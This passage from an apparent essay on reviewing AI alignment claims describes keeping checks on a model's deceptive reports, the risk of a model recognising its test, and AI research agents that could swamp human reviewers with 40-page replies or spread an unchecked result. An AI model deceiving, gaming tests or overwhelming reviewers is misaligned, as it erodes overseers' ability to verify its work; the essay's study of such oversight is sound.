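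The head of security therefore halts the plan to end the checks but lets the company use the training method, which cut deception by five-sixths in ordinary tasks. The research team gets one two-week extension to answer the objection about retraining. If it doesn't answer by then, the checks continue until the company pays for another review.

Three months later, the organiser compares everyone's estimates with the rate of deceptive reports that the checkers have found. If the head of security had overruled the objections and ended the checks, this comparison would have been impossible, and the company would have lost its best evidence of whether ending them was a mistake. A company that removes a safeguard over a critic's objection should therefore keep checking a small random sample, perhaps one report in 100.

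### The order of reading

Reviewers have to form their judgements privately before they see one another's opinions, because they can't set those opinions aside afterwards. Suppose the three specialists had met first. The alignment researcher, who knows the field best, says that the real danger is a model that recognises the test. The other two defer and spend their hours on that danger. The panel then submits three versions of one objection, and nobody mentions the misleading answers or the limits of a sample of 600.

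The AI reviewers go first because they are cheap. If they find on the second day that the scoring program is broken, the company can stop before paying for most of the review. The human specialists don't see the AI reviewers' comments until they have submitted their own, for the same reason they don't see each other's.

Experiments take the most resources, so the red team works after the specialists, whose doubts can help it decide what to test. But a team that only follows up other people's doubts will miss what they missed. In the example, the red team spends its first 20 hours without reading the objections, and it thinks of the monthly retraining during that time.

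### Delay and clutter

A review can fail through delay, even if nobody rejects an objection. If the company may use a result unless a critic proves it wrong by a set date, the research team benefits from replying slowly. If any open objection blocks the result indefinitely, a critic can block it by never accepting an answer. Both tactics work less well if the company can't use the result during the dispute, the deadline can be extended only once, and the arbiter can close the dispute.

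Delay does more harm when AI agents do the research, because they keep working while people deliberate. In two weeks they could write dozens of papers that assume the honesty result is correct, and a correction would have to reach all of them. The company should mark the result as under review wherever the agents read it, and list any work that relies on it.

Too many minor objections can do as much damage as delay can. Suppose the two AI reviewers in the example make 80 comments in total. At 20 minutes for each written reply, the research team would need almost 27 hours, which is more than it has set aside for replies, and it might get to the psychologist's objection last. So the organiser lists minor comments separately, and the team can fix those problems without replying. The arbiter reads ten of these comments at random, in case someone has graded a serious problem as minor.

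The research team can cause the same problem with its replies. Its agents could produce a 40-page answer to each objection within minutes, and a reviewer paid for 12 hours could not check them all. Each reply should fit on one page and point to the run, file or calculation that supports it. If the arbiter can't find the evidence from that page, the objection still counts as unanswered.
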